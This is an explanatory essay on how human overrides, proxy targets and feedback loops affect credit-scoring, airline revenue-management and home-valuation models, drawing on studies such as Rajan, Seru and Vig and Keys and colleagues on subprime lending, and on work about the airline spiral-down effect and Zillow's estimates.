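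BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores*, published in 2002, advised banks to examine every override, including loans on terms that differed from the standard for the applicant's score. It warned that an override without a documented explanation could be a problem. Following the score required no such explanation, but an officer who made a low-side override had to write one, and might have to defend it if the borrower defaulted or the bank's overrides turned out to favor one group. Refusing a good borrower cost the bank $300 in the example above, but nobody would trace that loss to the officer.

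### Longhofer's argument and the other contributors

In *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, an article for the Boston Fed, the Wichita State University economist Stanley Longhofer argued that "override" is the wrong word for mortgages. He wrote that a mortgage scoring model sorts applications into Yes, No and Maybe. Lenders approve nearly all the Yes applications. The No group is small because people with very weak applications rarely complete them, and lenders generally review even those again. The rest are Maybes, and the model has made no decision on them that a lender could override. Longhofer thought credit cards were different because the score is often the only thing the lender considers.

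Longhofer thought human review of the Maybes was essential. A model cannot properly assess a run of missed payments caused by an illness from which the applicant has since recovered, because these cases are too rare and too varied. If lenders stopped reviewing the Maybes, they would have to refuse them all or approve more people automatically. Refusing them would do the most harm to lower-income and minority applicants, who are more likely to have unusual files. Approving more of them automatically would increase losses and make mortgages more expensive. He accepted that review could conceal discrimination, but pointed out that this was equally true before scoring. He argued that scoring helped because it settled many borderline cases and gave underwriters more time for the unusual ones.

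This is a good description of how lenders could use a scoring model, but not necessarily of how they did. Longhofer himself recognized that lenders might be unwilling to reverse the model's conclusion, so that a Maybe would become a No without anyone deciding that it should. A review might take too much effort, or the companies that bought their loans might not want one that the model had "rejected".

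The four other contributors to the San Francisco Fed collection answered the same questions as Longhofer and were not replying to him, but several of their points bear on his argument. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups and public agencies, wrote that second reviews could seem "more theoretical than real" and merely confirm refusals. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo saw frequent overrides as a sign that the score omitted important risk factors and might need rebuilding. Dan Immergluck, a researcher on fair lending, warned that a lender could leave overrides to mortgage brokers, so that its own records would show almost none.

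Stein also wanted to restrict override authority to a few senior employees. This would make overrides more consistent and easier to monitor, but so few people could review only a limited number of files. If Longhofer was right about the size of the Maybe group, Stein's remedy for unfair overrides could have produced more of the empty reviews he complained about.

There is little evidence on how well loan officers used their discretion. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank reported that a committee there met weekly to review every refused mortgage application from a minority applicant. The bank's refusal rate for African American applicants in its home market was 25% below the average for lenders there. This figure is encouraging, but it comes from the bank, which also credited its sales targets and staff training. None of the five contributors reported how overridden loans performed, which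 is the most direct test of whether the officers had useful information that was missing from the score.

### What weakened review

Of the factors that weakened human overrides, workload has the best evidence. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes companies whose staff adjusted 75% of their software's sales forecasts on average. The figure was 91% at a food manufacturer, but about 8% at a retailer where four people handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week. That left each person about 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week.

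But heavy workloads do not always lead to deference. At Zara, having one more price to set made managers in countries with company-owned stores 6.8% more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow it more. The hotel managers usually left the old price in place, neither following the software nor overriding it. Overloaded staff seem to choose whatever takes the least thought, which may be the recommendation, an old rule or no change. If a firm makes the recommendation the easiest option, staff should therefore accept it more often as workloads grow, whether or not it is good.

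The effect of making disagreement difficult is harder to separate from that of workload. Garcia and colleagues estimate that working out a price by hand took hotel managers about ten times as much effort as looking at a recommendation and copying it, and the managers did not have to justify their decisions to anyone. RealPage's alleged rules for refusing a recommended rent would have made disagreeing more work. They probably discouraged some justified refusals, but no experiment has compared the same staff with and without such rules.

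Legal risk clearly changed lending policy, as the limits on overrides after the Deposit Guaranty settlement show. The number of good loans these limits prevented is unknown. Some of the overrides they prevented were discriminatory, so weaker review was partly a tradeoff for fairer treatment.

Loss of practice is the least documented of these pressures. Employees who rarely set prices may get worse at it, and new employees may never learn. In laboratory experiments by Cleophas and Schüetze, participants who managed bookings improved with repetition when demand changed over the booking period. This suggests that practice builds the skill, but the experiments don't show how quickly people lose it. Lack of practice also doesn't easily explain the hotel managers' behavior, since they still set about 12,000 prices by hand in the study's main sample.

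A firm could measure the loss by having staff write down their own price for a sample of rooms or flights before they see the software's, and tracking how the two compare over several years. It could also use these records to tell whether staff who accept a recommendation agree with it or merely defer to it.

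## Targets that stood in for what the firm wanted

Overrides can correct a wrong price or a wrong refusal, but they help much less if the firm has chosen the wrong target. Software can only optimize what someone can measure, so firms often give it a proxy target, a quantity that stands in for what they want. A mortgage lender, for example, wants borrowers who will keep paying for up to 30 years, but it uses a credit score as a proxy because it can get one in a few seconds.

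Some proxies are wrong from the start. A FICO score ranks people by their chance of a bad credit event within two years, which can be as minor as one missed payment. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) cites Freddie Mac research showing that the score's power to predict mortgage defaults drops by about a quarter over three to five years. The airline code that priced each flight on its own bookings had a similar fault. A firm can find such a fault by comparing the proxy with later results, and it may reasonably decide to keep using the proxy. Mortgage lenders did, since a score that loses a quarter of its predictive power is still useful.

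Other proxies work well until people respond to them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. This kind of failure is harder to guard against because the proxy passes every test on past data.

A target can also match what the firm wants and still harm other people, as when the rent that earns a landlord the most leaves tenants worse off. The firm then has little reason to change the target.

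Subprime mortgage scoring is mainly an example of Goodhart's law, and economists have studied it closely enough to show how much of its failure the law can explain.

### What investors knew about a subprime loan

Subprime mortgages are loans to people with poor credit, typically with little or no down payment. Such lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. Over the same period, lenders increasingly securitized these loans, pooling them and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) puts the securitized share of new subprime loans at about 30% in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

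Investors knew the borrowers only through a list of facts about each loan, including the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented any income and assets. Rating agencies put similar facts into statistical models to estimate how many loans in a pool would default. A loan officer could find out more, for example that the applicant's job was at risk or that an appraiser had inflated the value of the house. A lender had no credible way to pass on this soft information, because if investors paid extra for loans that the lender vouched for, the lender could vouch for all of them.

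Rajan and colleagues modeled a lender in this position. It sees the recorded facts for free and can pay to learn more. Investigating is worthwhile only for applications between the strong and the hopeless, much like Longhofer's Maybes. Once the lender expects to sell a large enough share of its loans, investigating even these costs it more than it saves, so it relies on the recorded facts alone.

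### A default rate that depended on the loan officer

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score. Half have a 4% chance of default and half have a 12% chance, but the recorded facts don't distinguish the two groups. A loan officer who interviews the applicants can tell them apart, and refuses the riskier half. The lender makes 500 loans, of which 20 default. A statistician who fits a model to these loans will correctly conclude that borrowers with this score default at a rate of 4%.

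The lender then stops interviewing and approves everyone. Now 20 of the safer borrowers and 60 of the riskier ones default, which makes 80 defaults in 1,000 loans, or 8%. The model still predicts 4%, because the scores are the same as before.

Using the earlier figures of a $300 gain on each repaid loan and a $4,000 loss on each default, the break-even default rate is about 7%. The model therefore recommends approving these applicants and implies a profit of $128,000 on the 1,000 loans. The loans actually lose $44,000.

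The lender may still have good reason to stop interviewing. Suppose an interview costs $20, or $20,000 for all the applicants. Lending to the riskier half would lose $108,000, so a lender that keeps its loans should pay for the interviews. A lender that sells 90% of its loans, at a price that depends only on the recorded facts, bears $10,800 of that loss. Interviews cost the lender more than they save it once it sells more than about 81% of its loans, or a smaller share if it earns a fee on each sale.

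Refitting the model to newer loans helps, but only gradually. If the data contain the 500 loans from before the change and the 1,000 from after it, the model will learn a rate of 100 in 1,500, or 6.7%. This is closer to the true rate but still below the break-even rate, so the model will still recommend approval.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody manipulates the measure, for example by inflating a credit score. Here the score still describes each applicant as accurately as before, but it predicted a 4% default rate only when combined with the loan officer's interview. The statistician had measured the two together, so the prediction no longer held once the lender removed the loan officer.

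### Subprime loans from 1997 to 2006

Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of this change in a database that covered more than 90% of securitized subprime loans. They could not observe soft information directly, so they examined how well the recorded facts explained the interest rates borrowers paid. If loan officers use their own impressions to set rates, two borrowers with the same score will often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

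Interest rates also became more uniform among people with the same score. The spread shrank by nearly 7% a year for scores below 600, where a loan officer's judgment should matter most, and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that cheap money from investors led lenders to knowingly accept riskier people. Lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, and the spread would have widened.

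In *The failure of models that predict failure*, the journal version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe the change more broadly. Lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors and ignored other facts relevant to credit, so the rates became worse predictors of default.

In the 2009 version, Rajan and colleagues then tested what this did to default models. They fitted a standard model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew over time. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans from 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

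Part of the error in the later years came from falling house prices and part from old data. To separate these causes, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year to all earlier loans. They then added the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known.

| Loans from | Shortfall in predicted default rate, model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted model with actual house prices |
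|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

About half of the refitted model's error therefore remained after the adjustment for house prices. The adjustment made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, as one would expect, since the national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

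The pattern of the errors fits the loss of screening fairly well. They were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. From 2003 they were also larger for low-documentation loans, on which borrowers did not have to prove their income, than for fully documented ones. When Rajan and colleagues ran the same test within the early period, predicting defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. They also checked whether borrowers had manipulated their scores, since a manipulated score should drop soon after the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the model worked best.

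Still, the study infers the loss of soft information from its expected effects. The data did not show how much each lender securitized, so the main comparison is between years, and much else changed in the mortgage market between 1997 and 2006.

### The dispute over 620

Keys and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing borrowers from the same period. They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans to people with scores of 620 or more, a habit that came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines. Someone with a score of 619 is almost the same risk as someone with 620, so if their loans performed differently, the likely reason would be how carefully lenders had checked them.

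In data on more than a million securitized loans from 2001 to 2006, there were about twice as many low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often, a difference of half to one percentage point, although they should have been very slightly safer. Interest rates and down payments were about the same on both sides. The number of fully documented loans jumped similarly at a score of 600, but their default rate did not jump significantly, which suggests that checking mattered less when the file already contained proof of income.

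Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers with credit scores above 620 less carefully but dispute the reason. In 1995 Freddie Mac had asked for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive review between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also built these thresholds into their underwriting software, which many lenders used even for loans they meant to keep or sell elsewhere. On this account, lenders were following instructions and would have been less careful above 620 whether or not they could sell the loans.

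It can be sensible for a lender to give detailed reviews only to applicants below a certain score. A review costs about the same for every applicant but catches fewer bad risks as scores rise, so at some score it stops being worth the money. Defaults will then jump just above that score, because the lender has decided that preventing them would cost too much.

Bubb and Kaufman tested the two explanations with data that included loans lenders had kept. Among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, but the share of loans lenders sold did not rise. Defaults jumped at 620 even among the loans lenders kept. The threshold also persisted after private securitization collapsed, and the jump in the number of loans was largest in 2009 and 2010, when almost no private market was left.

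Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans and one in which private firms did. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. A later paper, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), used both securitized and bank-held loans and again found that securitization weakened screening of subprime low-documentation loans, partly because lenders could sell some loans faster. Bubb and Kaufman had found only small differences in selling time.

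Their argument about 620 is the stronger one. If defaults also jump among loans that lenders kept, the jump cannot be good evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. But the study of loans from 1997 to 2006 doesn't depend on the threshold, so its main point stands. Both sides agree that lenders used a score to decide which applicants to check more carefully. The default rate at 619 therefore reflects the detailed review as well as the borrowers, and a model that attributes it to the borrowers alone will be wrong if the review stops.

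### House prices and later model failures

Some economists doubt that securitization was the main problem. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (Frame, 2017) reviews the research and concludes that the trouble may have been visibly riskier loans, with low credit scores and small down payments, rather than securitization itself. US house prices peaked in July 2006 and fell by more than 27% over the next five and a half years, leaving many borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. Analysts at large investment banks understood that a fall in prices would cause many subprime defaults, but they thought a large national fall was very unlikely.

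Frame's review also contains some evidence that incentives mattered. Low-documentation loans did especially badly, but they did better when the securities' issuer was affiliated with the lender or had a reputation to protect.

A more direct challenge comes from *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. Kiefer and Mayock fitted default models to loans from each year between 2004 and 2016 and used each model to predict defaults in all the other years. Private securitization had largely disappeared after 2008, so if it had caused earlier models to fail, models of later loans should have worked well.

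Models of mortgage default often predicted poorly when conditions changed. A model fitted to home purchase loans from 2009 predicted 42% too many defaults among loans from 2015, even when Kiefer and Mayock supplied the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment. Machine learning, which can pick up more complicated patterns, typically did worse than the standard method. Models were more reliable when conditions barely changed. A model fitted to 2012 loans was off by at most 20% on the number of defaults in each of the next four years.

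Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how the facts on an application relate to what later happens to borrowers. For example, among loans from 2007, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among purchase loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. The difference could have changed even if lenders did nothing differently, because a small down payment is much riskier when home prices are about to fall.

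These results show that default models can fail without private securitization, but they don't rule out a loss of screening before 2007. Kiefer and Mayock found errors in both directions. A model fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted more than four times as many defaults as occurred among 2015 loans, while one fitted to 2015 loans failed to predict 84% of the defaults among 2007 loans. Lost screening should produce too few predicted defaults, mostly among borrowers whom a loan officer would have examined closely. Rajan and colleagues found this pattern while house prices were still rising. Lenders also continued to sell loans after 2008. In 2019 they sold about 60% of new mortgages through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the government agency Ginnie Mae, though these three could monitor lenders more closely than scattered investors could.

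Both explanations are probably right for different parts of the error. Lost screening is the better explanation for loans from 2001 to 2004, and house prices account for a large part of the additional error in 2005 and 2006. The share that remains in those two years after adjusting for house prices is an upper limit on the effect of lost screening, because false information on applications could also have contributed.

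The two explanations also lead to different advice about data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may make a model worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that data from a mix of good and bad years generally made the standard models more stable, though it did little for machine learning models. A long record helps a model handle booms and busts, which recur, but not a way of lending that nobody has tried before.

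### Model errors, false data and reckless lending

Some bad subprime loans cannot be blamed on the models. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil studied loans at a major national mortgage bank between 2004 and 2008. Loans that came through outside brokers went bad more often than those the bank made itself, and recorded facts about the loans and borrowers explained over three-quarters of the difference. A reasonable model could have identified most of this extra risk, yet the bank made the loans. Low-documentation loans also had higher delinquency, but this came from things the records did not show, and about half of it may have been due to borrowers' falsified incomes.

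A model may accurately predict a 12% chance of default, well above the break-even rate, and the lender may still approve the loan because it can sell it. The fault then lies with the lender and whoever sets its incentives. If a broker who earns a fee on each completed loan records an income of $90,000 for someone who earns $50,000, the model may be sound but its data are false. In the screening example, by contrast, every recorded fact is true and the lender follows the model, but the predicted default rate is half the true rate.

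People caused that error too, but they need not have been dishonest or even careless. The loan officer stopped doing work that no longer paid, and the statistician fitted the model correctly. The mistake was to assume that lending would continue as before. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data may not hold when the rules or incentives people face change.

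In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors know that lenders have stopped screening, so they pay less for the loans. It is less clear whether real investors and rating agencies knew. If the agencies had expected the extra defaults, they should have required more protection against losses for the safest securities in the pools where the models were most wrong. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between this protection and the models' errors. In November 2007, after the market had fallen sharply, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

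These faults need different remedies. Checking tax returns would catch false incomes. A lender that ignores accurate predictions needs different incentives, not a better model. An investor would have to monitor how lenders worked, as well as how their loans scored, to detect lost screening, such as by auditing a sample of files to see whether anyone had interviewed the borrower.

Congress addressed incentives in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required firms that securitize mortgages, or the original lenders, to keep a 5% interest in them. In the example above, a lender that kept 5% would bear $5,400 of the $108,000 loss from the riskier borrowers, and would still save money by skipping the $20,000 of interviews. It would have to keep about 19% for the interviews to cover their cost.

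## Models that learn from the results of their own decisions

Refitting the subprime default models to newer loans made them more accurate, but refitting can make a model less accurate when the system's own decisions shape the new data. An airline that sells too many seats cheaply will record few full-fare sales. If its software treats those sales as a measure of full-fare demand, it will put even more cheap seats on the next flight. The forecasts will look accurate because the software predicts low full-fare sales and the cheap seats it releases keep them low.

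### The spiral-down effect

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyzed this process mathematically. Some customers would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. When they do, the airline records fewer high-fare sales and lowers its forecast of high-fare demand. Following Littlewood's rule, it then reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers. More cheap seats go on sale for the next flight, more of these customers buy them, and the forecast falls again.

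Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example in an earlier conference paper with the same title. A flight has 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. Three groups of customers arrive one after another, averaging 50 people each. The first group will buy only at the low fare, the second is flexible, and the third will buy only at the high fare. Once the low-fare seats are gone, the second and third groups, about 100 people, are willing to pay the high fare. For that demand, Littlewood's rule reserves 95 seats for the high fare, the best possible protection level.

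The airline does not know that flexible customers exist. It believes that 75 people want only the low fare and 75 want only the high fare, so it follows the rule and holds 70 seats. This mistake loses some revenue, but updating the forecast after each flight does far more damage.

In a simplified case, exactly 50 people from each group turn up for every flight, and the airline uses the high-fare sales on one flight as its forecast of average demand for the next. On the first flight, the low-fare group buys the 30 cheap seats, and the other 100 people compete for 70 seats at the high fare. The airline sells all 70, turns 30 people away, and lowers its forecast from 75 to 70. The rule holds 65 seats for a forecast of 70.

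| Flight | Forecast of high-fare demand | Seats held | High-fare sales | High-fare customers turned away | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 35 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 65 | 61 | 61 | 39 | 88.3 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 70.0 |

The airline never sells more high-fare seats than it holds, so its records cannot show that it held too few. Because the low fare is more than half the high fare, the airline follows Littlewood's rule and holds slightly fewer seats than it forecasts. The forecast drops to the number of seats held, and the airline then holds fewer still. Once it holds fewer than 50, flexible customers start to get cheap tickets too. In the end its forecast of zero high-fare sales is correct, because it sells every seat at the low fare and turns away 50 people who would have paid the high one.

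Kleywegt and colleagues let arrivals vary randomly and used a more gradual updating method. In ten simulated runs that started with all 100 seats protected, the protection level fell toward zero, the worst possible value, over about 2,000 flights.

In this example, the airline could avoid this problem by counting the customers it turned away. After the first flight it would record a high-fare demand of 100 and immediately protect 95 seats. But *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) shows that counting them does not always work. Its example is a 60-seat flight with fares of 400 and 100, and 50 customers who would all pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The airline records every customer and begins by holding all 60 seats for the higher fare, which earns 20,000. It sees a demand of only 50, so it then holds 50 seats and offers the other 10 at 100. The first 10 customers buy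 those, and recorded high-fare demand drops to 40. The decline slows because the airline forecasts from its whole history, but by the 257th flight everyone pays 100 and revenue has fallen by 75%. If there were more customers than seats, the same updating would raise the protection level instead.

### Whether airlines met it in practice

Cooper and colleagues proved that the spiral-down effect happens under certain conditions, but did not measure it at an airline. Kleywegt and colleagues wrote that some practitioners already knew of the effect and that Boyd, Kambour and Tama had shown it by simulation in 2001.

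The best evidence that airlines had the problem comes from people who worked on their systems. Fiig, Isler and colleagues, who included Belobaba and specialists from Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) and Swiss, describe it in *Optimization of mixed fare structures*. Restrictions such as minimum stays had kept many flexible customers out of the cheap fares. After 2000, competition from low-cost airlines led to simpler fares with few or no restrictions. Fiig and colleagues considered the assumption that each customer wanted only one fare questionable but tolerable before this change and almost completely invalid after it, and they describe the spiral as the consequence. Because the old assumption caused revenues to spiral down in such markets, an MIT thesis, Dar (2006), tested seat-control methods in simulations of them.

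According to *Review of revenue management methods with dependent demands* (2010), many carriers decided that their traditional systems were not working with the new fares and switched to rules of thumb. By spring 2008, only 22% had installed software designed for lightly restricted fares. This evidence does not show how much revenue any airline lost to the spiral, and low-cost competition would have reduced revenue anyway.

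Staff may also have stopped the spiral before it went far. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates a similar process in stock control, where a firm that runs out of a product mistakes low sales for low demand and orders less. The paper calls this outcome unrealistic because any inventory manager would use judgment to correct such forecasts. The analysts in the study by Hortaçsu and colleagues, who inflated forecasts to offset low fares, would also have counteracted such a spiral.

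### Forecasting what customers would do

The more direct remedy is to forecast what customers will buy from each possible set of fares, instead of treating high-fare demand as a fixed number. Talluri and van Ryzin (2001), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, worked out how to do this for a single flight. In their example, an airline can offer fares of $800, $500 and $450, the cheaper two with restrictions. If it offers only the $800 and $450 fares, 30% of arriving customers buy the first and 50% the second, so it earns $465 per arriving customer. Adding the $500 fare brings in the remaining 20%, but another 20% switch down from $800. The airline then earns $505 per arriving customer, only $40 more, and uses an extra fifth of a seat to do so, which is $200 per extra seat.

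If a seat is worth $300, the airline should close the $500 fare and keep selling the $450 one. Traditional software could not do this because it closes the cheapest fare first.

Fiig and colleagues found a way for airlines to keep their old optimizers by changing the fares they enter. In one of their examples, fares have no restrictions, so everyone buys the cheapest one available. When the lowest open fare is $600, the airline sells about 77 seats and earns $46,100. Opening a $400 fare attracts 27 more customers, but everyone now pays $400, so revenue drops to about $41,500, a loss of $172 for each extra customer. If the airline enters –$172 for that fare instead of $400, the optimizer will keep it closed.

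The 2010 review reports revenue gains of 5% or more from tools of this general kind. Cruder corrections are less effective. Eijken simulated a version of Belobaba's method that allows for some customers buying a higher fare when the lower one has sold out, and found that it weakened the spiral but did not eliminate it. Eijken also warned against making it the main goal to stop the spiral, since a method can do that and still earn little.

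### Price experiments

All these remedies require an estimate of how many customers would pay more, which an airline can learn only by charging different prices. Software that always chooses the price that currently looks best may vary it too little for its estimates ever to reach the true values, however much data it collects. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin, 2022) calls this problem incomplete learning and cites research in which misjudging customers' sensitivity to price by 20% reduced revenue by up to 4%.

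Their solution is to choose prices by

expected revenue − weight × remaining uncertainty about price sensitivity.

With a weight of zero, the software behaves like an ordinary revenue management system. A higher weight makes it try more informative prices, which lowers revenue now and may raise it later. In simulations with ten possible fares from $50 to $230, the best weight earned 78% of the possible gain over random pricing, compared with 71% for the ordinary system. At higher weights, the revenue lost by experimenting exceeded the revenue gained from better information. In one case where the best fare was $110, the ordinary system charged $90 or less 38% of the time. The simulated flights had unlimited seats and only one unknown quantity, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real airline.

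Airlines can run such experiments in real markets. *Managing Airfares Under Competition* (2023) describes one in which an airline redesigned its fare menus on 5,000 itineraries to reflect differences in quality between itself and its competitors. The experiment showed that the airline had been losing potential revenue with its existing menus. It could hardly have learned this from its booking records alone, since they contained no sales from the new menus.

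### Borrowers whose repayment nobody sees

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it may never discover that it was wrong to refuse a group. Suppose two groups of applicants both have a true default rate of 5%. The lender makes 20 loans to each, and by chance one borrower defaults in the first group and two in the second, so it estimates the rates at 5% and 10%. With the earlier figures of $300 gained on each repaid loan and $4,000 lost on each default, lending breaks even at a default rate of about 7%, so the lender refuses the second group from then on. It would have earned an average of $85 on each of those loans, but it gets no new data and its estimate stays at 10%. If it had instead accepted a group that was too risky, it would soon have seen the defaults and corrected its estimate.

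This loop differs from the airline's because the error does not have to grow to do harm. It only has to persist.

Missing outcomes also make a model look better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that repeatedly scored applicants, lent to those with the best scores and retrained its model on the results. About 1% of the loans the model would have approved went bad when they tested it on past borrowers, compared with about 21% when they tested it on new applicants drawn from the whole population. The past borrowers were an easy test because earlier versions of the model had already rejected most of the risky applicants.

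### Correcting for the missing outcomes

Statisticians have several ways to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, and each depends on why the lender refused them. If the lender based its decisions only on facts in the file, accepted and refused applicants with the same facts should repay at the same rate. The lender can then give extra weight to the borrowers who most resemble the people it refused. For example, if it accepted one in five applicants of a certain type, each accepted applicant counts as five. This method doesn't work for types of applicants the lender always refused, because it has no borrowers of those types to reweight.

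The assumption behind reweighting fails when loan officers use information that is not in the file. If an officer approves a low scorer after learning that an illness caused the missed payments, that borrower is probably safer than refused applicants with the same score. In 1979 the economist James Heckman introduced a method that addresses this by modeling approval and repayment together. Its standard form assumes that the unrecorded influences on both follow a normal distribution. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, Heckman's method did badly when the lender followed the scoring model closely, and it beat their own method only when officers overrode more than about 20% of the model's decisions.

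Their method uses a simple model to guess the outcomes of some refused applicants. It leaves out those very unlike past borrowers, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those so similar to past borrowers that they add little. It then trains the main model on the real and guessed outcomes together. In the simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to missing outcomes. The benefit disappeared when the lender accepted more than about 20% of applicants.

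Kozodoi and colleagues also tested the methods on real loans from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and employed three of the researchers at the time. They measured the share of loans that would be bad if the lender accepted the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants. The share was 23.9% when refused applicants were ignored and 22.1% with the new method. Assuming that everyone refused would have defaulted was much worse than ignoring them, at 31.4%.

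Improving the test of the model raised estimated profit more than improving its training. To test the model, the researchers gave each refused applicant a random outcome based on an earlier score, measured the model's performance, and averaged the results over many repetitions. They estimate that using this test to choose how many applicants to accept would increase profit by as much as 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with as much as 2.1 cents for the improved training. Both estimates depend on assumed loan terms. The earlier scores are also imperfect, but in the simulations, using even quite poor scores made the test more accurate than leaving out refused applicants.

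### Approving some applicants at random

Kozodoi and colleagues could check all this because Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved normally. No statistical correction can establish such a figure without assumptions about the refused applicants. Loans that officers approve by override are a poor substitute for random approvals, because officers pick applicants they trust.

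Approving loans at random is expensive. The study's profit calculations assume an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount due on each default. Under these assumptions, each random loan would have earned about $59 less than a normal one, or roughly $117,000 in total. A company making small loans can afford this, but a mortgage lender could not. Borrowers who take on debts they cannot repay also bear some of the cost.

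A lender can reduce the cost by experimenting only near the cut-off. In the example above, the lender wrongly believes that a group of applicants has a 10% default rate. If that estimate were right, the lender could expect to lose $26,000 by approving 200 of them at random. If the true rate is 5%, it can expect to make $17,000 and will have good reason to start lending to the group again. With 1,000 such applicants a year, lending to them would be worth $85,000 annually. But the lender would learn nothing from this experiment about applicants far below the cut-off.

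### Zillow's home estimates

Zillow, an American property website, publishes value estimates, called Zestimates, for 104 million homes. Buyers and sellers can see the estimates, and Zillow uses the prices they agree on to calculate new estimates. An estimate that is too high could therefore raise the price of one home and then the estimates for its neighbors.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. Zillow's estimates and home prices would move together even if nobody looked at the estimates, because both reflect what a home is worth. To isolate the effect of the estimates on prices, the researchers used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Estimates jumped when the algorithm changed, while the homes' real values presumably did not.

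In one study, a 1% higher Zillow estimate led sellers to ask 0.73% more. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. Zillow's estimates then moved toward the asking price as soon as a home was listed, and toward the sale price once it sold.

The feedback loop therefore exists, but errors in it fade. Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised all the estimates by an average of 20%. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Each effect in the chain is less than one-for-one, so an error shrinks every time it passes from an estimate to a price and back. Zillow also averages over many comparable homes, which cancels out errors in individual prices.

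The 0.08% figure leaves out any effect that a higher asking price has on the sale price. But even if asking prices passed fully into sale prices, a 10% error in the estimate would raise the sale price by only about 8%, so the error would still shrink, though more slowly. Real data from the start of the pandemic are consistent with the simulation. In some neighborhoods, homes already on the market in March 2020 sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their asking prices, and in others for unexpectedly low ones. The gap between the two kinds of neighborhood closed within a few months. The study covers only the published estimates, not Zillow's separate home-buying business, which lost money.

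Home-price estimates differ from the airline example because they receive more outside information. Home buyers inspect the house and compare it with others, so their offers help correct a bad estimate. In the airline example, holding one seat fewer reduced recorded high-fare sales by exactly one seat, and nothing corrected the forecast. A lender gets no information about the people it refuses, so its error stays the same.

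### What an overseer would have to monitor

Forecast accuracy is a poor way to detect these loops, even though it is the obvious thing to monitor. In the airline example, the forecast was never off by more than five seats, and it became perfect when revenue was at its lowest. Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Part of the difference arises because the estimate for a listed home uses the asking price, which an earlier estimate had influenced. The 6.9% figure is a better guide to how accurate the algorithm is without an asking price.

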